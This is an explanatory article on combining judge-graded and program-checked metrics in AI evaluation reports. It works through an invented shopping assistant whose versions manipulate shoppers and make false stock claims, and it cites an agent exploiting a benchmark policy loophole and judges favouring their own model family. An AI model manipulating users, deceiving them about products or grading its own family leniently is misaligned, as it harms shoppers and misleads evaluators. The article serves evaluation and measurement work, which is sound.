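# Combining judge-graded and rule-based metrics in AI evaluation reports

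## The two kinds of metric and the problem of combining them

An AI evaluation gives an AI system a set of tasks and scores its outputs. Developers use the scores to decide whether a new version is ready for release, and customers use them to choose between products. Both groups usually see the scores in a report that summarizes thousands of outputs in a few headline numbers.

The numbers in reports on systems that talk to people tend to be of two kinds. A rule-based metric is a score that a fixed program computes, for example by running a unit test or counting words. A judge-graded metric is a score or verdict that a large language model (LLM), an AI system that reads and writes text, gives to another model's output by following written instructions. Practitioners call this "LLM-as-a-judge" and call the judge an "autograder". Both terms appear in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*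 (2026), a guide for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Programs and judges make different kinds of errors, and their scores often come in different units. A report's writer still has to draw conclusions from both, and often wants a single ranking.

### Scores from a program, scores from a judge

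*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) provides a clear example of a rule-based metric. It sets up a mock online shop whose database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. A language model plays a customer. The system being tested is an agent, meaning that it can act as well as talk, and it can look up and change orders within the shop's written policy. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money, and wants to be told both amounts.

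When the conversation ends, a program compares the order database with the one end state that the task's writers marked as correct. It also searches the agent's messages for the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The task scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

None of these steps requires an opinion about the conversation. Yao and colleagues made this possible by rewriting each customer's instructions until they were certain that only one final database was possible. They also concede that a score of 1 may not be enough for success, because an agent could send back the bottle without asking the customer to confirm, which the policy forbids, and still leave the database in the right state. The opposite error also occurs. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, reports that the company's model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written in the successor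 benchmark, τ²-bench, because it found a loophole in the policy that got the user a better result than the task's writers had foreseen.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of a judge-graded metric. The test, used at the research institute RAND, has 48 open questions about biology techniques, which a language model had answered at length. Each question has its own list of 1 to 22 criteria for a good answer. In the simplest set-up that Dev and colleagues tried, the judge receives a single prompt with the grading instruction, the question, the answer, a scale that describes each possible score, and the format for its reply, and it returns a number. A program that matched words would be of little use here, since a correct answer can make the same point in many ways.

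The written list of criteria is the rubric. The International Network's guide defines the term more strictly, as a set of discrete scoring levels, each with explicit criteria, that testers develop with subject experts. In everyday use, a rubric can be as short as three statements for the judge to mark true or false. A judge can misapply even a good rubric. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both kinds of grading on 120 desktop-computer tasks, using the same checklist for both. Hard-coded checks matched the verdict of human annotators on 113 tasks, and an LLM judge matched it on 95.

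Evaluations of agents typically use both kinds of metric on the same conversation. In an example from Anthropic, a frustrated customer wants a refund. The judge decides whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and kept to the policy it had looked up. A program checks that the support ticket is closed, that the refund went through and was no larger than 100, and that the agent verified the customer's identity first.

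The same example separately lists "tracked metrics", such as the number of turns in the conversation and the delay before the first word of a reply. These work well as diagnostics, which are metrics that a writer reports to explain or qualify a headline result, without ranking systems by them. Any metric can be a diagnostic, depending on how the writer uses it. Anthropic's example limits the conversation to ten turns and also tracks the number of turns.

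### Why reports came to hold both

Exact matching, in which a program compares an answer with a stored correct one, was long the dominant scoring method. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (published test sets with a scoring method) from conference papers up to 2024. Exact matching featured in 81.3% of them and was the only method in 40.7%. LLM judges featured in 17.1%, and human ratings in 13.0%. Only 3.1% relied on an LLM judge alone, so more than four in five of the benchmarks that used one also used another method.

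Exact matching works when a question has one short right answer. It starts to fail as soon as models answer in sentences. When Liang, Mai and colleagues, in *HELM Lite*, scored the chat models of 2023, some models lost marks for a correct answer in the wrong format because they were "too chatty", even after explicit instructions about the format. Liang and colleagues defended the penalty for cases where another program will read the output, and warned readers that the scores were strict in this respect. (The wider project, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, entered maintenance mode in June 2026.)

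Looser matching has a different problem. ROUGE, an older measure for summaries, counts the words that a summary shares with a reference text. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a summary can score well on ROUGE and still give a wrong date. Longer texts also tend to score better because they cover more words.

People can grade open-ended answers, and expert graders remain the standard for checking other methods, but human grading is slow and expensive. Dev and colleagues ran a small pilot with untrained graders, three for each of two benchmarks, and found that their best judge did as well or better in less than a thousandth of the time and for less than a thousandth of the money. They urge anyone who builds such a judge to validate it against experts first. Still, savings of that size explain why a team with a thousand conversations to grade will use a judge for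 whatever a program cannot grade.

### A shopping assistant in three versions

Suppose a company has built a shopping assistant, a chatbot that helps people choose a product and then places the order. The company runs three versions, A, B and C, through 1,000 test conversations each. All figures in this example are invented.

| Metric | Who or what scores it | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean helpfulness (0 to 100) | Judge | 92 | 78 | 70 |
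| Conversations flagged as manipulative | Judge | 12% | 3% | 1% |
| Task success | Program | 84% | 79% | 74% |
| Conversations with a false claim | Program | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| Successful conversations that were also flagged (number) | Both | 110 | 25 | 8 |

The judge scores the helpfulness of each conversation from 0 to 100, and the table shows the mean. The judge also answers yes or no for the manipulation flag, where manipulation means influencing someone by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons and accurate information. A program measures task success much as τ-bench does, by checking that the final order matches the request. Another program compares every statement about price or stock with the catalogue and counts a conversation as containing a false claim if any statement contradicts the catalogue.

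The flag and the false-claim check partly overlap. An assistant that says "only two left" when the warehouse holds forty has made a false claim, and probably a manipulative one. If it plays on a shopper's worry about disappointing a child, everything it says about price and stock may be true, and only the judge could detect the manipulation. A wrong price, on the other hand, can be a mistake with no manipulation involved.

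The last row needs its own count because it can't be calculated from the percentages. Version A has 840 successful conversations and 120 flagged ones, and those totals allow an overlap of anywhere from 0 to 120. The actual overlap is 110, so nearly all of A's flagged conversations ended with the order the shopper had asked for, and the success metric gives each of them full credit.

A's helpfulness score of 92 also deserves some suspicion, given that 9% of its conversations contain false claims. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, graders commonly rate whether a response *seems* helpful, often without checking that it is correct. A confident, well-phrased answer can therefore score highly even if it is false. Readers also can't safely compare the 92 with another company's helpfulness score. The catalogue of safety benchmarks in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) has many cases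 where the same metric name covers different judges and different ways of combining results, yet readers often rely on the names and headline numbers.

### One number for each version

Five rows are hard to fit in a headline, and the company wants to know which version to release. The usual solution is a composite index, a single number computed from several metrics. For example, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a familiar index for language models, combined ten benchmarks in late 2025, including tests of mathematics, programming and telecom customer service, according to *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025).

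Metrics in different units must be normalised, or put on a common scale, before they can be combined. *MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems improve machine-learning methods, scales each metric so that the worst existing method scores 0 and the best existing method scores 0.5. The score for a task setting is then a weighted mean of the metrics, with weights that people chose.

For the shopping assistant the arithmetic can be simpler. All four main metrics already run from 0 to 100, and the only snag is that for two of them a high number is bad. Subtracting each harm rate from 100 turns it round, so that A's 12% of flagged conversations becomes 88% unflagged. The plain average of the four numbers then gives:

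| Version | Helpfulness | Not flagged | Task success | No false claim | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 88 | 84 | 91 | 88.75 |
| B | 78 | 97 | 79 | 99 | 88.25 |
| C | 70 | 99 | 74 | 99 | 85.5 |

Version A ranks first, even though the judge flags it for manipulation four times as often as B and it makes false claims in nine times as many conversations. Compared with B, A gains 19 points, 14 on helpfulness and 5 on task success. It loses 17 points, 9 on manipulation and 8 on false claims. Averaged over the four metrics, the 2-point difference gives A a half-point lead.

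An average is a compensatory rule, a way of combining metrics in which a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, one more point of mean helpfulness offsets ten more flagged conversations in every thousand. Choosing a plain mean sets this trade-off, even if nobody at the company ever agreed to it.

A composite index can instead equal its worst component. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), tested a risk index called CoRIx on three chatbot applications, combining expert annotators' labels with the impressions of people who had used the applications. A meal planner scored 6.30 out of 10 overall, where higher means riskier. NIST also reports the component scores, which were 6.30 on scripted prompts, 3.39 when testers tried to break the application's rules, and 2.80 in ordinary use. In all three published examples, the top score equals the worst of the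 scores directly below it, so a good result in ordinary use does not offset a bad one elsewhere.

A's first place has some justification, because it completed 840 orders correctly and B completed 790, so fifty more shoppers got what they wanted. Whether that outweighs ninety more flagged conversations depends on how bad the manipulation is and what the company owes its customers, neither of which is in the table. A beats B on two metrics and loses on the other two. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested LLM judges on 1,345 conflicts between criteria and found that judges without a reasoning step picked winners that the rubric did not support, at rates between 9% and 81%. A plain average also produces a winner when criteria conflict, though it does so by arithmetic.

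The units are a further weakness. Liang and colleagues considered averaging the metrics in HELM Lite and rejected the average as easy to understand but "dubious semantically". A mean makes sense only where differences on the scale have a definite size, and *Beyond Arrow* (2026) finds that they don't for criteria that only rank systems, such as interpretability. The gap between 3% and 12% of conversations flagged is ninety conversations. The gap between 78 and 92 on a judge's helpfulness scale is harder to interpret, yet the whole ranking depends on it, and A and B would tie if the judge had put A at 90.

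Evaluators have no settled convention to fall back on. Consistent practices for valid and transparent evaluation are "only beginning to emerge", in the words of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance that ran until March 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts summary statistics for headline comparisons and calls them insufficient on their own. So whoever writes up the shopping assistant has to settle the following questions, and in roughly this order, since a mistake in an early answer carries through to the later ones:

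1. For each claim about the assistant, should a program decide, or a judge, or both?
2. How often is the judge wrong, and what becomes of the 12% and the 3% after a correction for its errors?
3. If there is to be a single index, which scales, weights and formula should go into it?
4. When helpfulness and manipulation rise together, how much of the change can a reader still see in a blended score?
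5. Is any failure serious enough to act as a gate, a condition that a version must meet before its other scores count?
6. Would A still lead B if the writer had made other, equally defensible choices?
7. Which figures and which choices should the writer print, so that a reader can check the ranking and disagree with it?

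## Choosing a rule, a judge or both for each claim

Whether a program or a judge should score something depends on the claim that the score will support. Teams often start from a metric they already have and then look for words to describe it. The safer order is:

1. Write down the sentence that the report will print.
2. Name what a person would have to look at to know whether the sentence is true of one conversation.
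3. If a program can verify that evidence, use a rule.
4. If it can't, use a judge, and word the judge's question so that a "yes" means the sentence is true.

Sometimes a program can verify only part of the evidence. Then it helps to split the claim and print two sentences.

### The shopping assistant's four claims

| Claim about one conversation | Evidence | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant placed the order the shopper asked for | The final order and the shopper's instructions | Program |
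| The assistant made a false claim about price or stock | Its statements and the catalogue | Program |
| The assistant was helpful | The whole conversation | Judge |
| The assistant manipulated the shopper | The whole conversation, including what the shopper revealed about themselves | Judge |

Task success is the easiest case because the testers wrote the shopper's instructions and so know which order should exist at the end. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a larger test of the same kind, AutomationBench-AA, which gives agents 657 office tasks in simulated business software and grades the final state with programs alone. The claim in the report must still be as narrow as the check. For version A, the report can say "The order matched the request in 84% of conversations" but not "The assistant served 84% of shoppers well", because 110 of those 840 conversations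 also carry the manipulation flag.

A rule works well for false claims because the catalogue holds the right answer for every price and stock level. Finding those claims in ordinary prose is harder. A program can easily match "two left", but not "nearly gone". A company could use a language model to find the claims and code to compare them with the catalogue. Artificial Analysis does something similar in ITBench-AA, where agents diagnose faults in computer systems. An LLM, instructed not to score anything, matches the component names in the agent's answer to those in the answer key, and a formula computes the score.

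A judge's score may be a plausible number rather than the result of a calculation, which is a good reason to keep arithmetic away from the judge. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a mock pre-surgery clinic built from LLM agents, with a judge comparing the agents' risk assessments. When the judge was asked how it arrived at its coverage score, its explanation was that it divided matched items by total items. The scoring prompt, which an LLM had also written, did not state that formula. Even if it had, it would still be unclear whether the judge had done the division.

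The judge grades helpfulness because there is no stored answer to compare against. A narrower claim would make the judge's work easier. For example, "the assistant answered every question the shopper asked" depends less on the judge's taste than "the assistant was helpful".

Manipulation as a whole needs a judge too, since an assistant can exploit a shopper's worry without saying anything false. A list of pressure words would flag an honest warning that a sale ends tonight and miss a calm remark aimed at that worry. The false-claim check can't replace the judge's flag either. In the invented figures, the judge flags 120 of A's conversations and the program finds false claims in 90, so at least 30 flagged conversations contain no false claim that the program found. For B, the same is true of at least 20 of the 30 flagged conversations. If the judge is right about these conversations, a report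 without the judge would miss all of them.

### How rules fail

A rule makes the same mistake every time, so running it again won't reveal the problem, and somebody has to look at the outputs. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, did this for a program that grades tool calls, the instructions an agent sends to other software. The program compares a model's list of calls with a stored correct list on four metrics: choice of tools, argument names, order, and coverage of the request. A human annotator reviewed its scores on 120 hard records and agreed with 92.7% of them overall, but with only 82.5% of the scores for argument names. The program deducts half the credit for a call with an extra argument, even if the tool accepts that argument, and the annotator often saw nothing wrong with it. Similarly, some disagreements about tool choice arose because the model had reached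 the same result with an equivalent tool.

Such a rule can be harsh. The formula for order compares the two lists position by position and divides the number of matches by the length of the correct list. If the correct list is *search, check stock, order* and a model looks up the shopper's address first, every later call is one place out. The order score is then 0 out of 3, although the model made all three calls in the right order. The annotator still accepted 97.5% of the order scores, so either such cases were rare or the penalty seemed fair.

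Format requirements cause the same problem outside tool calls. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, Artificial Analysis counts a file with a slightly wrong name as not produced, although a lawyer would probably open it anyway. Artificial Analysis notes that this can lower scores compared with Harvey's own looser matching.

Rules also miss paraphrases. In the mock clinic of Clegg and colleagues, an agent rewrote "arterial oxygen saturation" as SpO2, a standard abbreviation that shares no words with the original. A list of synonyms would help, but someone would have to show that it covers the variants in real records. For the shopping assistant, a rule probably undercounts false claims. If A falsely tells shoppers that an item is "practically sold out" and the program only reads numbers, the true rate is higher than 9%.

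The third kind of failure is giving credit for a surface feature. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 104 tasks with 250 real tools. One of its rules measures the share of calls that name an existing tool, and it gives full credit even if the tool is the wrong one. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model overall, scored 96.1% on this rule, but a judge gave it only 0.261 out of 1 for fulfilling the task. All 20 models scored at least 96%, so the metric is a reasonable check for invented tools but a poor measure of skill.

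### How a capable judge answers the wrong question

Judges misread outputs, and a writer needs to measure how often. A judge can also read an output correctly and still give a misleading score if its instructions cover something other than the claim.

Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, found this problem in his earlier work. In that work, three LLM agents planned a trip together, and the booking agent's instructions contained the wrong destination. He tested whether the mistake spread when all three agents could read each other's messages. A judge received six true facts about the trip and one agent's output, and counted any statement incompatible with a fact as a hallucination. The hallucination rate was 0.289 when the agents exchanged no messages and 0.554 when they shared everything, which made it look as if the booking agent's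 error had spread to the others.

The outputs suggested a different explanation. A planner might write that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task says Barcelona. This mentions the wrong city to point out the conflict, but the judge had instructions to flag it. Rodrigues therefore had three judges from three companies label every fact in 1,832 saved outputs as asserted wrongly, attributed to another source, asserted correctly, or absent. Message sharing raised the combined rate of wrong assertions and attributions by 0.200, which reproduces most of the original effect. It changed the rate of wrong assertions alone by −0.021 (95% interval −0.046 to +0.004). Of 50 outputs by teammates exposed to the wrong city, 49 attributed it to another source and one gave the right city, so none adopted the error.

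The question was wrong, so a better model would not have helped. The error also biased the comparison, because agents that can read each other's messages have more mistakes to report, which raised the score in the condition under test. A team that chose its set-up by this score would prefer agents that don't report conflicts.

No human has yet checked the labels behind the corrected null result, and later trials with Claude models as judges did not cleanly reproduce it. Asserted errors fell by 0.051 when two judges had to agree on a label, and rose by 0.016 when either judge was enough. Message sharing may therefore have a small effect in either direction, but nothing near the original 0.265.

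The same confusion could easily affect the shopping assistant's scores. Suppose the assistant says, "You saw it elsewhere for 30, but our price is 35." A program that compares every price in the conversation with the catalogue will count the 30 as a false claim. A judge asked whether a conversation "contains pressure tactics" may flag an assistant that warns a shopper about another site's fake countdown. The question should be whether the assistant itself used such a tactic on the shopper. In Rodrigues's study, asking the better question required no extra calls, because the four-label prompt also needs one call per output.

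### How three benchmarks divide the work

AgentJudgeBench evaluates LLM judges, so it scores every record with both a program and LLM judges. The six judges grade the same four metrics as the program, and a judge's agreement on each metric is 1 minus the gap between its score and the program's. Verma and colleagues used a program as the reference because another LLM's reliability would also have been in doubt, and people could not have graded 321,648 cases.

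A company can use this design wherever a program can check some of what its judge is grading. The program then gives a rough initial estimate of the judge's errors with little effort. But a judge that is good at spotting wrong prices may be poor at spotting exploitation, so the result doesn't apply to the manipulation flag. Agreement with the program is also an imperfect measure of a judge's accuracy. QwQ-32B, the judge that agreed with the program most when given the stored answers, ranked fourth when Verma and colleagues used the human annotator's verdicts instead.

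In *DEEPWEB-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) grade long research reports in small parts. Each task asks for a grid of answers to 8 questions about each of 8 companies or similar entities, and each of the 64 cells has its own reference answer, sources and scoring rule. The task score is the mean of the cell scores. They chose this over one judge score per report because a reader can audit a cell against its evidence, but can hardly do so with a single verdict on a long text.

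Under the scoring rules, a monetary figure within 10% of the reference earns full marks by default, and a figure outside that range earns half if its direction is right. If no authoritative source publishes the figure, a precise number earns nothing, and "not available" with a justification earns full marks. One model gave a profit margin of 52.3% for a Qualcomm product line, citing a blog post, and scored 0 because Qualcomm doesn't disclose that margin.

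Xie and colleagues contrast these rules with a "free-form judge", but the score is still judge-graded because a language model, GPT-5.5, applies the rules. The rules leave the judge less to decide. On a sample of 200 cells, its agreement with human graders reached a kappa of 0.82, where kappa corrects for chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa exceeded 0.90 on cells with a precise or "not available" answer, and most disagreements involved ranges, where the edge of the tolerance is unclear. The method requires a great deal of expert work, with 6,400 reference records for 100 tasks. Averaging the cell scores also gives no credit for a report's overall coherence.

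MCP-Bench uses rules and a judge for different claims. Programs check whether each call names a real tool, has correctly structured arguments and runs without an error. Those checks can't show whether the agent's plan made sense, so a judge, by default OpenAI's o4-mini, scores task completion, tool use and planning, with two sub-scores for each. The judge grades every task five times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and Wang and colleagues average the results.

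The published overall scores match a plain mean of four groups, one scored by rules and three by the judge. Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.921 on the rules, 0.278 on completion, 0.331 on tool use and 0.181 on planning, which average to its published 0.428. More than half of that total comes from the rules, which check that calls are well formed. GPT-5, the top model, scores 0.749 overall, and the rules account for only about 0.02 of its 0.32 lead over Llama. The rule-based group therefore barely separates the models, but it makes the weak ones look considerably better than they would on the judge's scores alone. Readers can see this in the separate columns of the results table, but not from the overall score.

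### Using both on the same item

Sometimes a program and a judge can both say something about the same claim. Developers then have four main ways to arrange them.

The cheapest is to run the rule first and send the judge only what passes. In Harvey LAB-AA, a criterion fails without reaching the judge if the agent produced none of the files it concerns. This saves judge calls, but every wrong rejection by the rule becomes final. With strict filename matching, an agent that misnames its only file fails the criterion and no judge ever reads the work. The arrangement is best kept for failures that a program can establish beyond doubt. (Letting one failed check cancel the rest of a score is a stronger step, and needs its own justification as a gate.)

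A rule can also override the judge. AA-AnalystAgent, another Artificial Analysis test, asks agents 80 quantitative questions about spreadsheets and documents. An LLM judge grades every answer using a reference answer and instructions on which forms are equivalent, such as 12.84% and 0.1284. A program then passes any answer that equals the reference in the same units and at the precision the question asks for, even if the judge failed it. The program can never fail an answer. This makes sense because a match is strong evidence that the answer is right, but a mismatch may only mean that the agent rounded differently.

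The override removes some wrong rejections but no wrong passes, so the remaining errors tend to be lenient. That may be a good trade here, because the headline score counts a question only if the agent answers it correctly in all five attempts, and a single wrong rejection would lose the agent the whole question. The design doesn't save money, since Artificial Analysis calls the judge even when the program could settle the answer, to keep its records and cost accounts uniform.

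The third arrangement is to show the judge the rule's result, or the reference answer behind it. This can help a judge that would otherwise have to work out the right answer itself. In AgentJudgeBench, it raised QwQ-32B's agreement with the program but lowered that of two stronger judges, GPT-5.4 by 1.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.9. Verma and colleagues then replaced the reference with one from an unrelated record. On medium and hard requests, Gemini's agreement with the program was the same with the wrong reference as with the right one, and 5.7 points lower than with no reference. QwQ-32B did about as well with the wrong reference as with none, so judges differ a lot in how much they rely on the reference they are shown.

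The larger problem is that once a judge has seen the program's verdict, its agreement with the program is no longer independent evidence. Verma and colleagues showed their judges a reference answer, not a verdict, but a verdict is probably an even stronger hint. A manipulation judge that receives the note "false claims found: none" may well become less strict on exactly the conversations where only a judge could detect the manipulation. The judge's flag and the program's false-claim rate would then rise and fall together partly because of the prompt, and a reader would mistake this for confirmation.

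The last option is to keep the two scores separate and have a person read the disagreements. This takes the most human time, but it can uncover faults in either scorer. In AgentJudgeBench, the annotator rejected 35 of the program's 480 scores, and the written reasons revealed the problem with extra arguments. But as Clegg and colleagues point out in their clinic, if two assessments miss the same risk, nothing prompts a human to look. A reviewer should therefore also read a random sample of the cases where the program and judge agree.

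For the shopping assistant, it is best to keep the judge's flag and the false-claim check separate, because they support different claims. Cases where the two disagree are worth reading, though they aren't necessarily errors. The judge may have missed a deception if there is a false claim but no flag, or misread a harmless remark if there is a flag but no false claim.

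## Measuring and correcting the judge's errors

The manipulation rates for the shopping assistant, 12% for version A and 3% for version B, count the judge's verdicts, and some of those verdicts are wrong. The judge can miss a manipulative conversation or flag an honest one. Its sensitivity is the share of manipulative conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of honest conversations that it leaves unflagged. Suppose the company's judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. (Like everything else in the example, these figures are invented.)

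If an assistant never manipulated anyone, this judge would still flag about 20 of its 1,000 conversations. If half of the conversations were manipulative, the judge would flag 410 instead of 500, because it would miss 100 and wrongly add only 10. A raw rate is therefore too high when the behaviour is rare and too low when it is common. This judge's errors cancel out at a true rate of about 9%. A's true rate is above that and B's is below it, so the raw figures make A look better than it is and B look worse.

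### The correction and its interval

Every flag is either a manipulative conversation that the judge caught or a false alarm, so:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate then gives the correction:

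true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for LLM judges. For A, the formula gives (0.12 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), which is 0.10 / 0.78, or 12.8%.

| Version | Flagged | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
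|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 12.8% | 9.8% to 15.8% |
| B | 3% | 1.3% | 0% to 3.3% |
| C | 1% | 0% | 0% to 0.5% |

The correction raises the ratio of A to B from 4 to about 10. About 103 of A's 120 flags are probably right, but only about 10 of B's 30 are, so many of the flagged conversations in which the program found no false claim may be the judge's mistakes. A led by half a point in the plain average of the four metrics, but with the corrected rates B leads by 88.7 to 88.5.

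The intervals assume that people labelled 500 manipulative and 500 honest conversations, and that the judge flagged 400 of the manipulative ones and 10 of the honest ones. These labelled conversations are the calibration set. Lee and colleagues calculate the variance of the corrected rate as:

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n test conversations and t is the corrected rate. The judge's specificity q₀ is estimated from m₀ honest conversations, and its sensitivity q₁ from m₁ manipulative ones. The first term is the uncertainty from the test set, the second from the specificity estimate, and the third from the sensitivity estimate. The interval is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance, with anything below zero cut off. Lee and colleagues also give a small-sample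 adjustment, which moves these intervals by less than 0.1 points.

Since B's interval reaches zero, "ten times as manipulative" would be a poor headline. The difference between A and B is much better established. If the judge makes errors at the same rates on both versions, the false alarms largely cancel, and the corrected difference is the raw 9 points divided by 0.78, or 11.5 points. Its interval is about 8.6 to 14.5 points if the two sets of conversations are independent samples.

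Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They compared an LLM judge's corrected verdicts on six models with the human votes. The correction reduced the bias for all six, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. However, the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

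### Rare behaviour and the importance of specificity

Small changes in the judge's assumed error rates affect A and B very differently:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | A, corrected | B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 13.9% | 2.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 12.8% | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 11.7% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 0.98 | 14.7% | 1.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 11.4% | 1.1% |

Changing the judge's sensitivity by ten points barely changes B's estimate, but changing its specificity by one point either doubles the estimate or reduces it to zero. Almost all of B's conversations are honest, so even a tiny false-alarm rate produces more flags than actual manipulation does. In a calibration set with 500 honest conversations, one point of specificity equals five conversations. If the judge had wrongly flagged 15 of the 500 instead of 10, the company would have estimated B's manipulation rate at zero.

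The variance has the same pattern. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for 57% of B's variance, and uncertainty about sensitivity for less than 0.1%. Even with unlimited test conversations, B's interval would extend about 1.6 points on either side of the estimate. The company would do better to use more of its labels on honest conversations. Under a rule of thumb from Lee and colleagues, a calibration set for B would hold about ten honest conversations for each manipulative one. With the same 1,000 labels, this would shrink the margin from 2.1 points to 1.8.

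Lee and colleagues show that, for the same number of human labels, a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than people alone only when the true rate is not too close to 0 or 1. For a judge that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of case, the true rate must be between about 17% and 83%. If the company instead spent its 1,000 labels on random test conversations, a third of them from each version, the margin for B would be roughly 1.2 points, well below the judge's 2.1. For A it would be about 3.6 points, compared with the judge's 3.0. However, the company can reuse a calibrated judge on the next version, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same.

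For version C, the formula gives −1.3%, which the table shows as zero. At a specificity of 0.98, the judge should produce about 20 false alarms even if C is entirely honest, but it flagged only 10 conversations. This could be due to chance, or the judge may make fewer false alarms on C than on the calibration set.

### Which conversations to label

At a true rate of 1.3%, the company would have to read about 39,000 of B's conversations to find 500 manipulative ones. It will probably look for them in A's conversations instead, or instruct an assistant to manipulate test shoppers. Lee and colleagues point out that the correction still works when the calibration set contains a much larger share of manipulative conversations than the test set, as long as the judge flags manipulative conversations at the same rate in both sets, and honest ones at the same rate in both.

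That condition is easy to break. Staged manipulation may be more blatant than real manipulation, which would make the measured sensitivity too high. Collecting the manipulative cases only from conversations the judge has flagged is worse, because the measured sensitivity will then always be 100%.

A judge's measured error rate also depends on the mix of easy and difficult cases. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that several judge designs were about 96% accurate overall, but only 57% to 70% accurate on ambiguous items. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, tested an automatic scorer that checks models' answers for invented facts. Its F1, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, was 0.669 on a sample chosen for its difficulty and 0.916 on a balanced sample. Difficult samples are useful for finding faults, but the error rates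 used for the correction should come from conversations as difficult as those in the test.

Plain agreement with humans is a poor substitute for the two error rates. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with a perfect human on 98.7% of B's conversations. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in a test of judges on one set of answers in six languages. One judge gave the same verdict on whether the answer was a refusal 99.89% of the time, yet its agreement corrected for chance was 0.00 because nearly every verdict was "no". For the same reason, a flag rate of zero is not reassuring by itself. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of customer-service agents, concludes that a judged rate of 0% places no limit on the true rate without independent human labels.

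A judge also needs separate calibration for each kind of output it grades. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared one model's grades with human grades on 24 text outputs and 24 visual ones from *EnterpriseClawBench*, a test built from real office tasks. The rank correlation was 0.79 for text and −0.26 for visual outputs such as slides. The samples are small, but a pooled correlation of 0.263 would not have accurately described either kind of output.

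### When error rates differ between versions

So far the calculation has used one sensitivity and one specificity for all three versions. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every version, its errors only shrink the difference between versions by a constant factor, as *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) explains. If they vary between versions, that variation causes part of the measured difference.

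A's true rate could be as low as B's 1.3% only if the judge falsely flagged about 11% of A's honest conversations, compared with 2% of B's. That could happen if A has an enthusiastic sales manner that the judge mistakes for pressure. Fifty honest conversations from A, labeled by humans, would be enough to notice a false-alarm rate that high.

A judge that favours its own model family makes errors in a predictable direction. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write 3,000 replies in simulated mental-health and companion chats, then had the same models grade all of them. On a scale from 0 to 5, Google's Gemini gave its own replies 4.14 on average, while the other two judges gave them 3.16. The OpenAI and Anthropic judges scored their own replies slightly lower than the other judges did.

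Suppose B runs on a model from the judge's family, and the judge therefore flags only half of B's manipulative conversations and only 1% of its honest ones. B's 3% flag rate would then imply a true rate of 4.1%, three times the estimate from the shared error rates. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a family that none of the versions uses. If all three versions use the judge's family, the ranking may still be correct, but all the rates could be too low.

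Correcting with the wrong error rates can be worse than not correcting. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this on biology questions with an answer key, which gives the true accuracy. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. An LLM judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points.

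The reason is that the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. The shopping assistant's judge has a J of 0.78, while Fiedler's judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in the error rates, and Fiedler's error rates were wrong for at least one of the models.

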